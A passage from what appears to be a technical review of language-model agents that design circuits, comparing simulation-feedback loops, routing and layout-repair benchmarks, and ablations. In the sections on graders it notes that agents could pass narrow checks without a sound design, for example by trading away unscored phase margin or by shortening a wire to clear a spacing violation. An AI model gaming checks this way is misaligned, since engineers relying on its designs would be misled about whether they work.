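| Set-up | Ideal converter (72 questions) | LTC3419 (72) | LTC7802 (112) | All 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 29.0% | 12.5% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| With datasheet search | 25.4% | 18.1% | 10.7% | 16.9% |
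| With SPICE | 64.4% | 48.6% | 39.3% | 49.0% |
| With both (SPICEAssistant) | 64.9% | 50.0% | 47.3% | 53.0% |

SPICE raised the overall solve rate by 34 percentage points, and the datasheet alone raised it by two. Nau and colleagues describe the full system's gain as "approximately 38%", meaning percentage points; the solve rate more than tripled. The median error on the numerical questions fell from 64% to 4%. The researchers ran the ideal-converter questions 40 times, enough to show that the gain there was very unlikely to be due to chance, but the simulations took too long to do the same for the two real chips.

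In one successful run, GPT-4o was asked to get 38 V from the LTC7802 circuit. It used the datasheet's output-voltage formula to change a resistor to 1,050 kΩ. The formula gives about 1,028 kΩ, but the error was harmless. The simulated output was only 25.56 V because the supply voltage was too low, and a step-down converter can't put out more voltage than it takes in. In response, the model looked up the chip's maximum input voltage, raised the supply, simulated again and submitted a correct netlist.

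Wiring questions on the two real chips went much worse than numerical ones. In one failure, GPT-4o had to connect the LTC3419's mode pin to the input voltage but connected the wrong pin. A SPICE netlist lists a chip's connections by position, without naming the pins. On its next attempt, GPT-4o renamed the right pin but wrote invalid syntax. A simulator can reject a netlist that doesn't run, but it can't show which of nine unnamed connections the datasheet calls "mode".

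The solve rate rose roughly fivefold as the number of simulation rounds increased, then levelled off after five rounds with some questions still unsolved. This fits the wiring failures, since another voltage reading is of little use to a model that has misread the pin order.

### Feedback or extra attempts

GPT-4o gave one answer without SPICE, but with SPICE it could discard several drafts before submitting. The two set-ups therefore differ in the number of attempts as well as in the information the model had. The number of attempts may matter, because in puzzle experiments by Stechly and colleagues, fresh guesses made without feedback and screened by a reliable checker did about as well as a loop that returned right-or-wrong verdicts.

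A fairer comparison would have GPT-4o write several netlists without seeing any results, simulate them all, and keep one that meets the target. Nau and colleagues did not run it, but their figures put a ceiling on how well it could do. If the model solves a question with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, at least one of five attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

Using the solve rates of GPT-4o alone, this gives 82% on the ideal converter, 49% on the LTC3419 and 31% on the LTC7802, or 50% across all questions. The real loop, which had SPICE but no datasheet, reached 49.0%.

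The calculation favors blind guessing because it treats all questions about one circuit as equally hard. If GPT-4o always solved the easy ones and never the others, five attempts would do no better than one. The true success rate for five blind guesses is probably well below 50%, and some of the gain probably comes from the measurements, as in the 38 V example. On the LTC7802, the loop solved 39% of the questions, above the 31% ceiling calculated for blind guessing. But GPT-4o alone solved only eight of those 112 questions, and if its true success rate were 10% instead of 7%, the ceiling would be 41%. The experiment shows that a model with a simulator designs far better power supplies than a model without one, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on the model understanding the readings.

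The distinction affects how far to trust an accepted design. In the probability model above, repairing detected faults raises the share of accepted designs that are correct, while redrawing until one passes leaves that share unchanged.

The loop also uses more compute, and a model without a simulator could use the same amount to reason longer before answering. GPT-4o did little such reasoning by today's standards, so a current model would presumably start from a higher baseline and have less to gain from the loop on questions this simple.

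### Early agents: AnalogCoder and EEsizer

Lai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AnalogCoder*, built what they believed was the first language-model agent for analogue integrated circuits. It writes Python, which models know far better than SPICE, and a library converts the Python into a netlist. Each draft goes through four checks:

1. Does it contain the requested nodes and components?
2. Does it simulate, with every transistor in its proper operating state?
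3. Does the output respond when the input voltage changes slowly?
4. Does the circuit do its job, for example amplify or oscillate?

If a check fails in AnalogCoder, the model receives the error, often with a suggestion such as raising the voltage at a transistor's gate. The model can generate the code up to three times. AnalogCoder solved 20 of 24 tasks, while standard GPT-4o solved 15. But AnalogCoder also had tailored prompts and a library of its own earlier successes, so the difference can't be attributed to the checks alone.

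*Masala-CHAI* (2024) partly separates the effect of AnalogCoder's feedback loop from the effect of training. On one of these tasks, ordinary GPT-4o had a 20% success rate inside the loop. A GPT-4o with further training on circuit netlists reached 40% without the loop and 60% with it. The loop therefore raised the trained model's success rate by 20 percentage points, and training added 40 points when both models used the loop. *SAFTAC* (2026), which trains open models with the help of simulation, also reports that running them inside the AnalogCoder loop further improves their results.

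*LLM-based AI Agent for Sizing of Analog and Mixed Signal Circuit* (Liu, Olowe and Chitnis, 2025) addresses sizing, which means choosing transistor dimensions in a given circuit so that it meets numerical targets, whereas Lai and colleagues focused mainly on whether a circuit works at all. The agent, later named EEsizer, proposes sizes, runs ngspice, compares the results with the targets and tries again. Liu and colleagues ran five models on seven small circuits, ten times each, with a limit of 20 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, and they also gave it a harder circuit, an operational amplifier (a high-gain building block) with 20 transistors and a 25-round limit.

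The amplifier tests had no version without feedback, but they did record when runs succeeded. At the first two sets of targets, six of ten runs passed, after 13, 16, 20, 23, 24 and 25 rounds. With a limit of 15 rounds, only one would have passed. Results for power supplies with one request each levelled off after five rounds, so the useful number of rounds depends on how many targets compete with each other. In the amplifier, fixing the output range tended to make something else worse. Liu and colleagues warned that more rounds would not guarantee success, because the model may swing back and forth between solutions.

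Agents can also use up rounds without gaining information by resubmitting an earlier design. During the development of *AnalogScout* (2026), a more recent sizing agent, 15.5% of the agent's simulation requests exactly repeated the text of an earlier design.

### AutoSizer: the same number of simulations for everyone

*AUTOSIZER* (Yu, Torbunov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for extra attempts more directly by allowing every method 300 simulated designs. Its agent leaves the numerical search to conventional optimisers, programs that try many values and move towards the ones that score well. The language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) reads the netlist, decides which transistor widths matter, sets a range for each and picks the optimiser. For one amplifier with four adjustable widths, it fixed one width and shortened the lists of candidate values for the other three, which cut the number of combinations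 from 6,561 to 80.

After a batch of simulations, the model receives a summary of the results. In one example, the best score had stopped improving after 72 designs, and all ten of the best designs used the narrowest permitted input transistors. This suggests that better designs lie outside the permitted range of widths, so the model can widen that range. It can also let a value it had fixed vary, or change the optimiser. Each run allows up to three cycles of 100 designs.

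Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of 24 circuits in an open-source chip process, ranging from a two-transistor inverter to voltage regulators and amplifiers with 35 transistors. They re-implemented several competing methods with the same language model, including EEsizer, in which the model proposes all the component sizes, and LEDRO, in which the model narrows the ranges that one fixed optimiser searches. The table shows the share of runs that met the specification, with three runs per circuit.

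| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, no language model | 93.3% | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| Bayesian optimisation, no language model | 80.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| EEsizer | 100% | 80.0% | 56.4% |
| LEDRO | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| AutoSizer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table shows that with an equal number of simulations, how a system uses them matters a great deal on hard circuits and hardly at all on easy ones. It doesn't show the value of feedback itself, because all of these methods receive simulation results. EEsizer, which reads results and proposes new sizes, was only slightly ahead of a genetic algorithm on the hard set. The methods did not use equal computing, since the 300-simulation limit excludes the language model's own computation.

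Yu and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to see what each contributes. On five circuits, the full system always met the specification. Without the outer cycle, in which the model reads the summary and revises the ranges, success fell to 50%. (The paper's discussion gives 20%, but the results report that figure for a version that also lacked the initial circuit analysis and the choice of ranges.) The version without the outer cycle found its best design after an average of 151 simulations, compared with 128 for the full system, so it was not short of attempts. This is better evidence than Nau and colleagues had that the content of the feedback matters, although it rests on about 15 runs per version.

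Choosing the ranges without first analysing the circuit also lowered the success rate. It was 73%, compared with 87% when the model skipped both steps and searched the full space. A badly chosen range can exclude every good design, leaving the optimiser with only bad ones to search, however accurately it simulates them.

### AnalogAgent: lessons from failed simulations

*AnalogAgent* (Bao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines how models lose simulator feedback in long loops. As rounds accumulate, a model tends to compress its history, and it drops the useful detail first. The paper follows an earlier system through 30 rounds on a comparator, a circuit that indicates which of two voltages is higher. In round 1, the text the model carried forward included the simulator's warning about a particular node and the steps the model had tried before giving up. By round 10, this text had shrunk to general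 rules about transistors. By round 30, it was a third of its original length and contained only a Python error. The model no longer received the simulator's diagnosis, although the simulator had worked properly throughout.

AnalogAgent divides the work between three agents. One writes the circuit code. Another runs the checks and turns failures into specific corrections. The third stores short rules, such as "every node needs a path for steady current", in a lasting memory. The system retrieves the relevant rules for later drafts and tasks. The benchmark has 30 tasks, most in AnalogCoder's style. On Pass@1, normally the chance that a single attempt gives a working circuit, AnalogAgent scored 92.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 97.4% with GPT-5. AnalogCoder-Pro, an improved AnalogCoder, scored 81.7% and 88.6% with the same models.

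The ablation used Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Version | Easy (8 tasks) | Medium (5) | Hard (17) | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 78.3% | 60.0% | 34.5% | 50.4% |
| No memory, no division of work | 82.9% | 64.7% | 43.7% | 57.7% |
| Memory only | 88.8% | 56.0% | 45.1% | 58.6% |
| Division of work only | 94.2% | 75.3% | 68.8% | 76.7% |
| Full system | 100% | 86.7% | 89.8% | 92.0% |

The last column averages over tasks. The paper reports 63.8% for the second row and 79.4% for the fourth, apparently averaging those two over the three difficulty levels instead, which makes memory alone look harmful. When all rows are averaged over tasks, memory alone adds one point, but it adds 15 points when a separate agent diagnoses the failures, presumably because the usefulness of stored lessons depends on the quality of the diagnosis.

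None of the rows cleanly removes the simulator. The second row, seven points above Gemini alone, is closest to a bare loop, though Bao and colleagues don't say exactly what that version keeps. Pass@1 also may not measure first-attempt success. In an appendix on smaller models, they write that they count successive refinement attempts rather than independent samples. If the main results do the same, 92.0% is the share of all attempts that worked, including late ones that benefited from earlier failures, and the success rate on true first attempts would be lower. The system also keeps its memory between tasks, so by the ninth task it has had practice that a plain model has not.

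Bao and colleagues did compare effort. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, AnalogAgent took 1.3 minutes and about 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) to reach its first success on an average task, compared with 2.1 minutes and 40,000 tokens for AnalogCoder-Pro. A larger search therefore doesn't explain the difference between those two systems.

The paper's results for smaller models show that a feedback loop can lower a model's score even when the simulator is good. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, scored 35.3% alone and 76.7% with AnalogAgent, but only 18.1% with AnalogCoder-Pro, which also runs simulations and returns the results. The reason is unclear, but a small model may handle the long instructions and error messages badly enough to break circuits it could have written unaided.

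### AaLLM: critic, evaluator and designer

In *AaLLM* (Habib, Hart and Fayazi, 2026), a Critic agent explains after each simulation which target the circuit misses and which components are responsible. An Evaluator tracks the trend over several rounds and intervenes when progress stalls, for example by forbidding changes to a certain transistor. A Designer then changes the component values. The agents, which run on Claude models, work on steady voltages first, then frequency response, then behaviour over time.

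Habib and colleagues tested the loop on 12 demanding sets of amplifier targets, twice each. With a standard two-stage amplifier, 22 of 24 runs met every target. The loop did equally well with a new circuit that another part of the system had generated. They also compared AaLLM with Atelier, an earlier agent that uses a numerical optimiser for sizing, on four problems with equal time limits. As with AutoSizer, the system that ran fewer simulations did better. AaLLM succeeded in all eight runs with 910 simulations in total, while Atelier succeeded in four of eight with 2,540.

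All four versions in the ablation include the Critic, the Evaluator, the Designer and the simulator, and differ only in the knowledge available to them, so the ablation does not test the effect of the three roles. The target was a gain of at least 46 dB and a bandwidth of at least 5 MHz using no more than 150 µW of power, with a limit of 20 rounds.

| Version | Average rounds | Gain | Bandwidth |
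|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.3 | 50.7 dB | 19.5 MHz |
| No search of design literature | 17.3 | 48.1 dB | 11.2 MHz |
| No rules of thumb from physics | 15.3 | 42.7 dB | 10.1 MHz |
| No requirement to keep paired transistors identical | 20.0 | 31.8 dB | 5.1 MHz |

The most informative result is in the last row, for an amplifier that compares two inputs through a pair of transistors that have to match. Without an explicit rule to keep them matched, the agents used all 20 rounds and still fell 14 dB short of the gain target, reaching about a fifth of the required amplification. The simulator reported the low gain every time, but the agents never discovered the rule, which a designer who knows it can apply without simulation.

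### CRAFT: designing by calculation

*CRAFT* (Park, Han and colleagues, November 2026) removes SPICE from the agent's feedback loop. Experienced designers often size a circuit by calculation first, using tables of how each type of transistor behaves, and CRAFT's agent works the same way. A service called DeX holds tables of current and other properties for a grid of transistor lengths, widths and voltages. The agent plans the circuit's voltages and currents, then queries DeX for the width that will carry a planned current. DeX can also solve the whole netlist from its tables and report the gain, the stability and whether each transistor is in its proper operating state. The agent revises the design until it passes according to DeX. HSPICE, a commercial simulator, checks the result only after that, outside the agent's control.

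The agent in CRAFT still receives feedback, because DeX solves Kirchhoff's current law, as SPICE does, and the agent drafts, measures and revises in a loop. DeX differs from SPICE in its speed and in the kinds of queries it supports. SPICE calculates a circuit's behaviour from a set of transistor sizes, while DeX can also calculate a size from a desired behaviour.

Park and colleagues tested this on the largest of their four circuits, an amplifier with 37 transistors, 53 values to choose, 20 specifications and 74 rules about the transistors' operating states. They gave an agent, Claude Opus 5.5, the same request ten times with DeX and ten times with HSPICE instead, allowing an hour for each run. All ten DeX runs passed, with a median time of 28 minutes. Six of the HSPICE runs passed and four ran out of time, with a median of 58 minutes. The experiment shows that faster and more flexible feedback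 helps an agent reach a good design sooner. It doesn't show that an agent with HSPICE can't reach one, because the four unfinished runs might have passed with more time.

The same study has the best evidence that a loop doesn't succeed simply by trying often. Park and colleagues also gave HSPICE to four conventional optimisers, with five runs each per circuit and up to 1,000 candidate designs per run. No run on any circuit met all the specifications. When two of the optimisers started close to a known solution, 18 of 32 runs found one, so the method itself was working. One agent run with HSPICE, which Park and colleagues followed in detail, used about 900 simulations, close to the optimisers' limit, and reached a final design. The agent did have a written description of the circuit and advice on method, which an optimiser can't use, but simulation results are more useful to a designer precisely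 when it can connect them to a cause.

Success depended heavily on the model. Park and colleagues gave three models the same tools and requests and ran each model 20 times across the four circuits. Opus 5.5 succeeded in all 20 runs, the older Opus 5 in 13, and Sonnet 5 in four.

Park and colleagues ran both CRAFT and AutoSizer with Opus 5.5 on the hard circuits from Yu and colleagues' benchmark. CRAFT met the specification in every run and AutoSizer in 92.3% of runs. CRAFT needed an average of 3 ngspice runs and 142 seconds, while AutoSizer needed 68 ngspice runs to reach the best design and took 522 seconds. In this test, the CRAFT agent did use ngspice for a few measurements that the tables handle poorly, mostly of behaviour over time. The change of model did not improve AutoSizer's success rate, which was 100% with the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, perhaps because AutoSizer relies so heavily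 on its optimisers.

*NEMESIS2.0* (2026) makes a similar substitution with fitted equations. Language-model agents build formulas that predict a circuit's performance from its transistor sizes, and an optimiser uses them to evaluate about 400 candidates a second without running SPICE. SPICE then checks the final design. Across seven circuits with 100 sets of targets each, 83.3% of designs met every target at the first attempt, and the rest did so within five attempts. About one in six designs failed at the first attempt, which supports keeping the final SPICE check.

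### The same simulator as guide and grader

In most of these experiments, the same program was used to guide the agent and to evaluate its success. Nau and colleagues acknowledge that their grader uses the same reading functions as the agent. The grader also measures only the property named in the question, so a netlist that reaches the requested ripple but shifts the output voltage would count as solved. AutoSizer uses ngspice both to score candidates during the search and to evaluate the final result.

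If the grader runs the same check as the agent, a design that passes the agent's last check will also pass grading, so the results can't show false passes. These experiments show that feedback raises the share of designs that meet a stated test, but they can't measure $b$, the probability model's term for the chance that a faulty design passes. They also leave out the main source of shared error, because researchers, not the agents, wrote the test setups and acceptance criteria.

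Some of the tests are narrow. For one type of amplifier, Yu and colleagues' benchmark measures gain, bandwidth and power, with one load and typical transistors. It does not measure phase margin, which indicates how close an amplifier is to oscillating when part of its output is fed back to its input. An agent could therefore sacrifice phase margin for bandwidth without lowering its score.

Liu and colleagues tested one of EEsizer's successful amplifiers across the range of input voltages. The agent had tuned the gain with the inputs at half the supply voltage. The gain and the rejection of interference varied widely at other input voltages, because no target covered them. The amplifier had also passed with every target relaxed by 5%.

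CRAFT comes closest to an independent check. For example, DeX uses an amplifier's frequency response to estimate how quickly it settles, while HSPICE simulates the settling directly, so comparing the two could have revealed an error in the estimate. Excluding two quantities with values close to zero, 95% of DeX's figures for the final designs were within 5% of HSPICE's. None of the larger differences changed whether a design passed.

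But HSPICE used the measurement definitions in the original request, so a load missing from the request would have been missing from both programs' simulations. It also simulated only typical transistors at 25 °C. AnalogScout's agents have to meet their targets across the whole range of manufacturing variation, supply voltage and temperature, so evaluating each design takes several times as much computation. All of these circuits are still schematics. None has been through layout checks or a simulation with extracted parasitics like the one in the IC-Atlas benchmark, and Yoshioka's converter lost more than 8 dB at that stage.

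## Controlled tests of design-rule feedback

The simulation experiments stopped at the schematic. In the next stage, an engineer or an agent places the parts and draws the conductors between them, and a design-rule check (DRC) tests the layout. One short circuit usually makes a board unusable, whereas an amplifier with a gain 1% below target may still work, so researchers mostly count the layouts with no violations.

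### Why one repair can cause another

When space is tight, an agent that moves one object to clear a violation can cause another. Suppose three tracks run side by side through a channel 1.00 mm wide between two rows of pads, and the manufacturer requires tracks and gaps of at least 0.15 mm. The three tracks and four gaps need 1.05 mm, which is more than the channel's width. The design-rule report lists one gap of 0.10 mm, between the left-hand track and the pads. If the agent moves that track 0.05 mm to the right, the next report lists the gap between the first and second tracks instead. Repeating this fix with each track can shift the violation across the channel to the other row of pads.

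Those reports are all correct, but none shows that the channel is too narrow for three tracks. One track has to move to another copper layer through a via, a plated hole that joins two layers, and the via needs space too.

A similar problem occurred on a large board in *PCBRouteAgent*. The agent laid a sensor's power track first and then couldn't route the clock and data lines past it. Changing layers got the two signals away from the crowded controller chip, but the power track blocked them at the other end. The repair step removed the unfinished attempts and kept the power track. The agent completed 70 of the board's 83 connections, while the original board has all 83.

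### PCBWorld: routing with and without feedback

*PCBWORLD* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment in which agents route circuit boards with KiCad's own tools. The parts are already in place, and the agent draws the copper tracks. It has six actions: select a net (a set of pads that must connect), start a route, extend it with a line, extend it and add a via, have KiCad finish the route to the nearest unconnected pad on the same layer, and release the net. KiCad works out the exact path of each line and can push other tracks aside or go around them.

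The environment counts violations from 38 KiCad checks, 35 of which KiCad treats as errors by default. Song and colleagues added the other three, which it treats as warnings, including the check for a pad whose connection doesn't match the schematic.

Language models and reinforcement-learning policies, which are small networks trained by reward, receive different feedback. A language model sees the updated board after each action, along with a note if KiCad refused its last move or the move had no effect. The violation list isn't in its prompt. A reinforcement-learning policy sees up to 32 violations, and they also determine its reward, which is the change in a board score $\Phi$:

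$$\Phi = -\left(f + \lambda_w \ell + \lambda_v n\right), \qquad f = 3\ln\left(1+\frac{x}{2}\right) + \sum_i \ln\left(1+\frac{x_i}{2}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the total track length, $n$ the number of vias, $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_v$ small weights, $x$ the number of nets with a violation and $x_i$ the number of violations on net $i$. Because of the logarithms, removing the last violation raises $\Phi$ the most. Clearing a board's only violation raises $\Phi$ by 1.62, while going from ten violations to nine on a single net raises it by 0.09.

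The benchmark has 679 real boards from open-source projects, of which 100 are small (up to 31 pads), 287 medium (up to 100) and 292 large (up to 2,103). It also has two generators of synthetic boards, one that keeps tracks on a grid and one that doesn't. The main comparison used 128 synthetic gridless boards, 99 small real boards and only ten medium ones, because running language models on them is expensive.

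The main measure is the clean pass, which requires completing every connection with no violations. The other seven are the share of connections completed, the number of violations, track length, via count, time, the gain in $\Phi$ and, for language models, how often the output isn't a valid KiCad file. Agents had five runs on each board, and the run with the largest gain in $\Phi$ counted.

To test feedback, Song and colleagues ran the same language models in three ways on the small real boards. The results for GPT-5.4 were:

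| How the model works | Clean pass | Connections completed | Violations per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time, seeing the board after each | 65% | 91% | 1.3 |
| All actions written in advance | 19% | 81% | 16.3 |
| Copper written directly into the board file | 2% | 55% | 34.6 |

The first two rows are a better test of feedback than the power-supply experiment. Both versions had the same actions, the same KiCad router and five runs, but only the step-by-step version let the model see the results of its actions. That version also called the model far more often, so it used more computing. When the model couldn't see the results, it still made most of the connections, but it rarely made all of them without breaking a rule.

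GPT-5.4 gained more from seeing the board than its two smaller versions, mini and nano. When the models had to write all their actions in advance, they scored almost the same, at 19%, 19% and 18%. With feedback, they scored 65%, 28% and 30%.

Retrying explains less of GPT-5.4's score than one might expect. A single run of the step-by-step version produced a clean board 42% of the time. If every board had a 42% chance on every run, the best of five would be clean 93% of the time, but the actual figure was 65%. The model must have failed every time on many of the boards it failed on once.

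Language models were not the best routers in the comparison. The table gives clean passes under the same best-of-five rule, except for deterministic programs, which ran once.

| Router | Synthetic | Small real | Medium real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freerouting, a conventional routing program | 100% | 80% | 78% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward after every action | 100% | 86% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward only at the end | 92% | 82% | 38% |
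| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 65% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33% | 34% | 0% |

The reinforcement-learning policies, which had trained only on synthetic boards, took about two seconds for a small real board, while GPT-5.4 took nearly four minutes. The second and third rows also show a modest benefit from more frequent feedback during training.

### Telling the model why a route failed

Four months later, *PCBRouteAgent* reported much better results on the same boards, partly from changing the information given to the language model. A script makes the first plan, shortest nets first, and KiCad's router attempts each connection. The model is called only when a connection fails. It receives the point where the track stopped, the objects that blocked it, the places where a via would fit and the routes that have already failed, then revises that part of the plan. The next table shows clean passes, with one scored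 board per task.

| Router | Synthetic (128) | Small (99) | Medium (10) | Large (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freerouting | 100% | 75% | 64% | 30% |
| Haiku 5.5, one action at a time in PCBWorld | 63% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| PCBRouteAgent's script, no language model | 96% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| The script with Haiku 5.5 | 100% | 93% | 80% | 10% |
| The script with Opus 5.5 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 40% |

Both Haiku 5.5 rows use the same model. It did worse than the script alone when it chose every action itself. When it only revised failed plans, its score on small boards nearly tripled, and it needed 172 model calls for all 247 boards instead of 22,529. The benefit of the revisions is clearest on medium boards, where the script alone completed 89% of the connections but didn't complete any whole board.

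The medium-board result for Opus 5.5 includes reruns after failed model responses and an automatic clean-up of track angles, so it isn't strictly a first attempt. The experiment also doesn't show that a language model revises better than a conventional program would, because the version without a language model never revises its plan.

KiCad both provided the feedback and graded the results, as ngspice did in many of the sizing experiments, so these figures can't show whether any designs passed despite being faulty.

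### PostEDA-Bench: violations that the tools leave behind

Unlike PCBWorld, *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave its language models a list of violations. Its benchmark, PostEDA-Bench, has 145 tasks, some on repairing chip layouts and the rest on meeting targets for speed, power and area. In a repair task, the model receives a layout and a list of violations, each with its rule, a short description and coordinates. The model can inspect nearby shapes, add or change a shape, move a block of the layout and rerun the design-rule check.

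The synthetic tasks contain violations that engineers or scripts introduced on purpose. The practical tasks contain violations that remained after a complete run of professional design software. On one processor layout, the software's own repair function only reduced the number of violations from 9,395 to 2,750. An engineer then found that each remaining problem needed between one and eight edits.

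Each of the eight models made five runs per task. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, cleaned the layout in 85.5% of runs on synthetic tasks and 36.7% on practical ones. GPT-5 fell from 84.5% to 31.3%, and the weakest model on practical tasks, Qwen3.5-9B, from 56% to 6%. All eight are old by now, so the size of the drop is more informative than the scores themselves. The results by level show where it happens:

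| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, one violation on its own | 94% | 92% | 94% |
| Synthetic, one violation in a full layout | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Synthetic, 5 to 15 violations close together | 54% | 62% | 44% |
| Practical, one edit needed | 63% | 57% | 58% |
| Practical, several edits needed | 6% | 18% | 2% |
| Practical, several violations | 9% | 26% | 9% |

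Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the rules but can't plan edits that affect each other. The third row supports this. On those tasks, GPT-5 removed 83% of the violations on average but fully cleaned only 54% of the layouts. In the rest, it typically left one violation after a series of interacting edits.

The limit on tool calls also accounts for part of the drop. The main runs allowed eight calls, and each inspection of the layout or rerun of the check used one. A repair that takes an engineer eight edits therefore leaves no calls for inspecting the layout. With 16 calls, Gemma 4's success rate rose from 82% to 95% on synthetic tasks and from 28% to about 43% on practical ones, which still left a large gap between the two.

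The benchmark also tested a second attempt that started from the original layout, with written lessons from the first attempt. This raised Gemma 4's practical score to 45%, hardly better than one uninterrupted run with the same total number of calls. Adding a picture of the layout raised the practical scores of all four models tested with it by 3 to 7 percentage points.

PostEDA-Bench counts a repair as a success if the final layout passes DRC. Liu and colleagues left out the layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) because the official rules for their chip process need an old version of a commercial program that few universities can now obtain. Without LVS, an agent could clear a spacing violation by shortening a wire until it no longer reached its destination, and the repair would still count as a success.

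### AMS-IO-Agent: rules supplied by engineers

An experiment that ran both checks gives some idea of how much LVS adds. In *AMS-IO-Bench and AMS-IO-Agent*, Zhang, Li and colleagues had an agent draw a chip's input/output ring, the frame of cells around the edge that carries signals and power in and out and protects the circuit from static electricity. Their 30 test cases come from ten real chip projects.

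With DeepSeek-V3 as its model, the agent produced 28 layouts that passed DRC and 23 that passed both DRC and LVS (77%). A benchmark with DRC alone would therefore have accepted five layouts that were manufacturable but didn't match their schematics. Claude 3.7 gave the same totals, and GPT-4o passed both checks in 19 cases. Most failures came from the ten hard cases, which have features such as double rows of cells and custom parts. DeepSeek-V3 passed both checks in three of those and in all 20 of the others.

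LVS was not a fully independent check here, because the agent generated the schematic and the layout from the same file, which lists every cell with its type and connections. A wrong cell type in that file would appear in both the schematic and the layout, so they would still match. Zhang and colleagues scored the file separately and found it correct in all 30 cases.

The agent had a good deal of human help. Its prompt included about 6,000 tokens of design rules and conventions, taken from the training material of a team of more than ten engineers. A fixed program then turned the agent's file into commands for the layout software, including the exact coordinates. The paper's ablation tried several combinations:

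| What the agent had | Passed DRC | Passed DRC and LVS |
|---|---|---|
| None of the additions | 0% | 0% |
| Engineers' rules only | 0% | 0% |
| Engineers' rules, with the model writing its own conversion program | 20% | 0% |
| Engineers' rules and the structured file, no conversion program | 0% | 0% |
| Rules, structured file and fixed program | 93% | 77% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the parts are essential, but no row of the table removes only the engineers' rules. The table shows that the rules were not enough by themselves, but not how much they contributed to the 77%. No row removes only the DRC and LVS feedback either, so the results are evidence more about the finished layouts than about the feedback loop. One of the agent's rings went onto a manufactured chip, which worked when the team measured it.

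### PCBSchemaGen: checking a schematic without simulating it

DRC and LVS can't find faults in the schematic itself, and SPICE can't check whether pin 7 of a real chip is the pin the designer thinks it is. A board built around a microcontroller is also hard to simulate as a whole. *PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the structure of the schematic against facts from datasheets.

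A language model first reads each chip's datasheet, gives every pin one of 32 roles, and fills in four kinds of standard constraint on how the pins may connect. The designing model receives this information and writes a short program that defines the schematic. A checking program that uses no language model then applies five layers of checks, covering electrical rules, pin roles, standard sub-circuits, the overall arrangement and the power supply. It returns a score between 0 and 1 and lists the pins at fault.

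The program checks the arrangement by graph matching. It turns the schematic into a graph with one point for each component, one for each net and a line wherever a component connects to a net. It has a library of smaller graphs, taken from manufacturers' application notes, for common arrangements such as a step-down converter. It tries to pair each point in a smaller graph with a point in the schematic's graph so that every line in the smaller graph has a counterpart. The search adds one pair at a time and backtracks when a pair doesn't fit.

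This can catch the swapped parts in the earlier low-pass filter. The filter's small graph would have a resistor between the input and the output and a capacitor between the output and ground. In the swapped version, the capacitor connects to the input and the resistor to ground, so no pairing works and the check fails. The electrical rule check (ERC) had passed both versions. The matching check compares only connections, however, so a filter with a cutoff of 1.59 kHz would also pass, even though the required cutoff is 1 kHz.

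Zou and colleagues tested the system on 62 tasks they wrote and 165 drawn from open-source schematics. Each run allowed one draft and up to three revisions. On the 62 tasks, the average pass rate across 11 models rose from 39.2% with the first draft to 65.6% with revisions. On the 165 tasks, the average across nine models rose from 16.7% to 38.7%.

They also gave a model the same number of attempts without feedback, a comparison the power-supply experiment lacked. Every row below is for Gemma 4 31B on the 62 tasks, with up to four drafts.

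| Feedback between drafts | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None, four independent drafts | 60.5% |
| Pass or fail only | 57.7% |
| The category of error | 60.4% |
| The pins at fault | 81.3% |

Feedback helped only when it showed where the error was. Learning only that a draft had failed, or what kind of error it contained, was no better than starting afresh. On the hardest tasks, 6.7% of independent drafts passed, compared with 47.1% of drafts made with pin-level feedback. Stechly and colleagues had found a similar pattern with GPT-4 on ordinary block stacking.

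The datasheet facts mattered even more than the feedback. Without them, Gemma 4 passed about 27% of the tasks and 2% of the hardest.

All these pass rates come from the checker that guided the model, but Zou and colleagues also had senior engineers review a sample without knowing the checker's results. The engineers judged 10 of the 150 designs that the checker had accepted to be faulty (6.7%), and 4 of the 150 that it had rejected to be correct. This review measured false passes directly, which the simulation experiments did not. The share of faulty designs that the checker accepts is a different figure, which depends on how many designs are faulty. If the checker accepts 80% of all designs and these error rates hold, it passes just over a fifth of the faulty ones.

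The datasheet facts can also cause shared errors, because the designing model's prompt and the checker both use them. If the language model that reads the datasheet mislabels a pin, the design can contain the mistake and still pass the check.

ERC alone would have been a much weaker check than the full set of layers. It passed 98.3% of designs for easy tasks and 84.9% for the others, while the full set passed 88.1% and 72.4%.

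### What a clean report leaves open

On one medium-sized board, PCBRouteAgent completed all 55 connections with no violations. Two of those connections were the data lines of a USB port, which carry one signal as a matched pair. Designers are advised to run such lines side by side and at equal length. On the original board they run together, and each is 30.25 mm long. The agent routed them along separate paths of 34.03 mm and 36.49 mm.

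The 38 checks that PCBWorld counts include KiCad's checks for the spacing of paired tracks and for differences in their length. But the agent's input listed the two lines as separate nets without recording that they formed a pair, and the final report showed no violations.

The difference in length is probably harmless on this board. The port runs at 12 million bits per second, so each bit lasts about 83 nanoseconds, and the extra 2.5 mm delays one line by roughly 0.02 nanoseconds. But separate paths can pick up different interference, and a much faster link with less margin could have received the same clean report. An electrical test, in simulation or on a real board, is needed to find out whether the port works.

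*EDA Bench*, a 2026 set of 35 circuit-board tasks, includes a controlled test of design-rule feedback. Its grader runs electrical and design-rule checks, but it also extracts the copper layout from the finished board, simulates it in ngspice and scores the behavior at the board's external connections.

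## Benchmarks that examine the finished design independently

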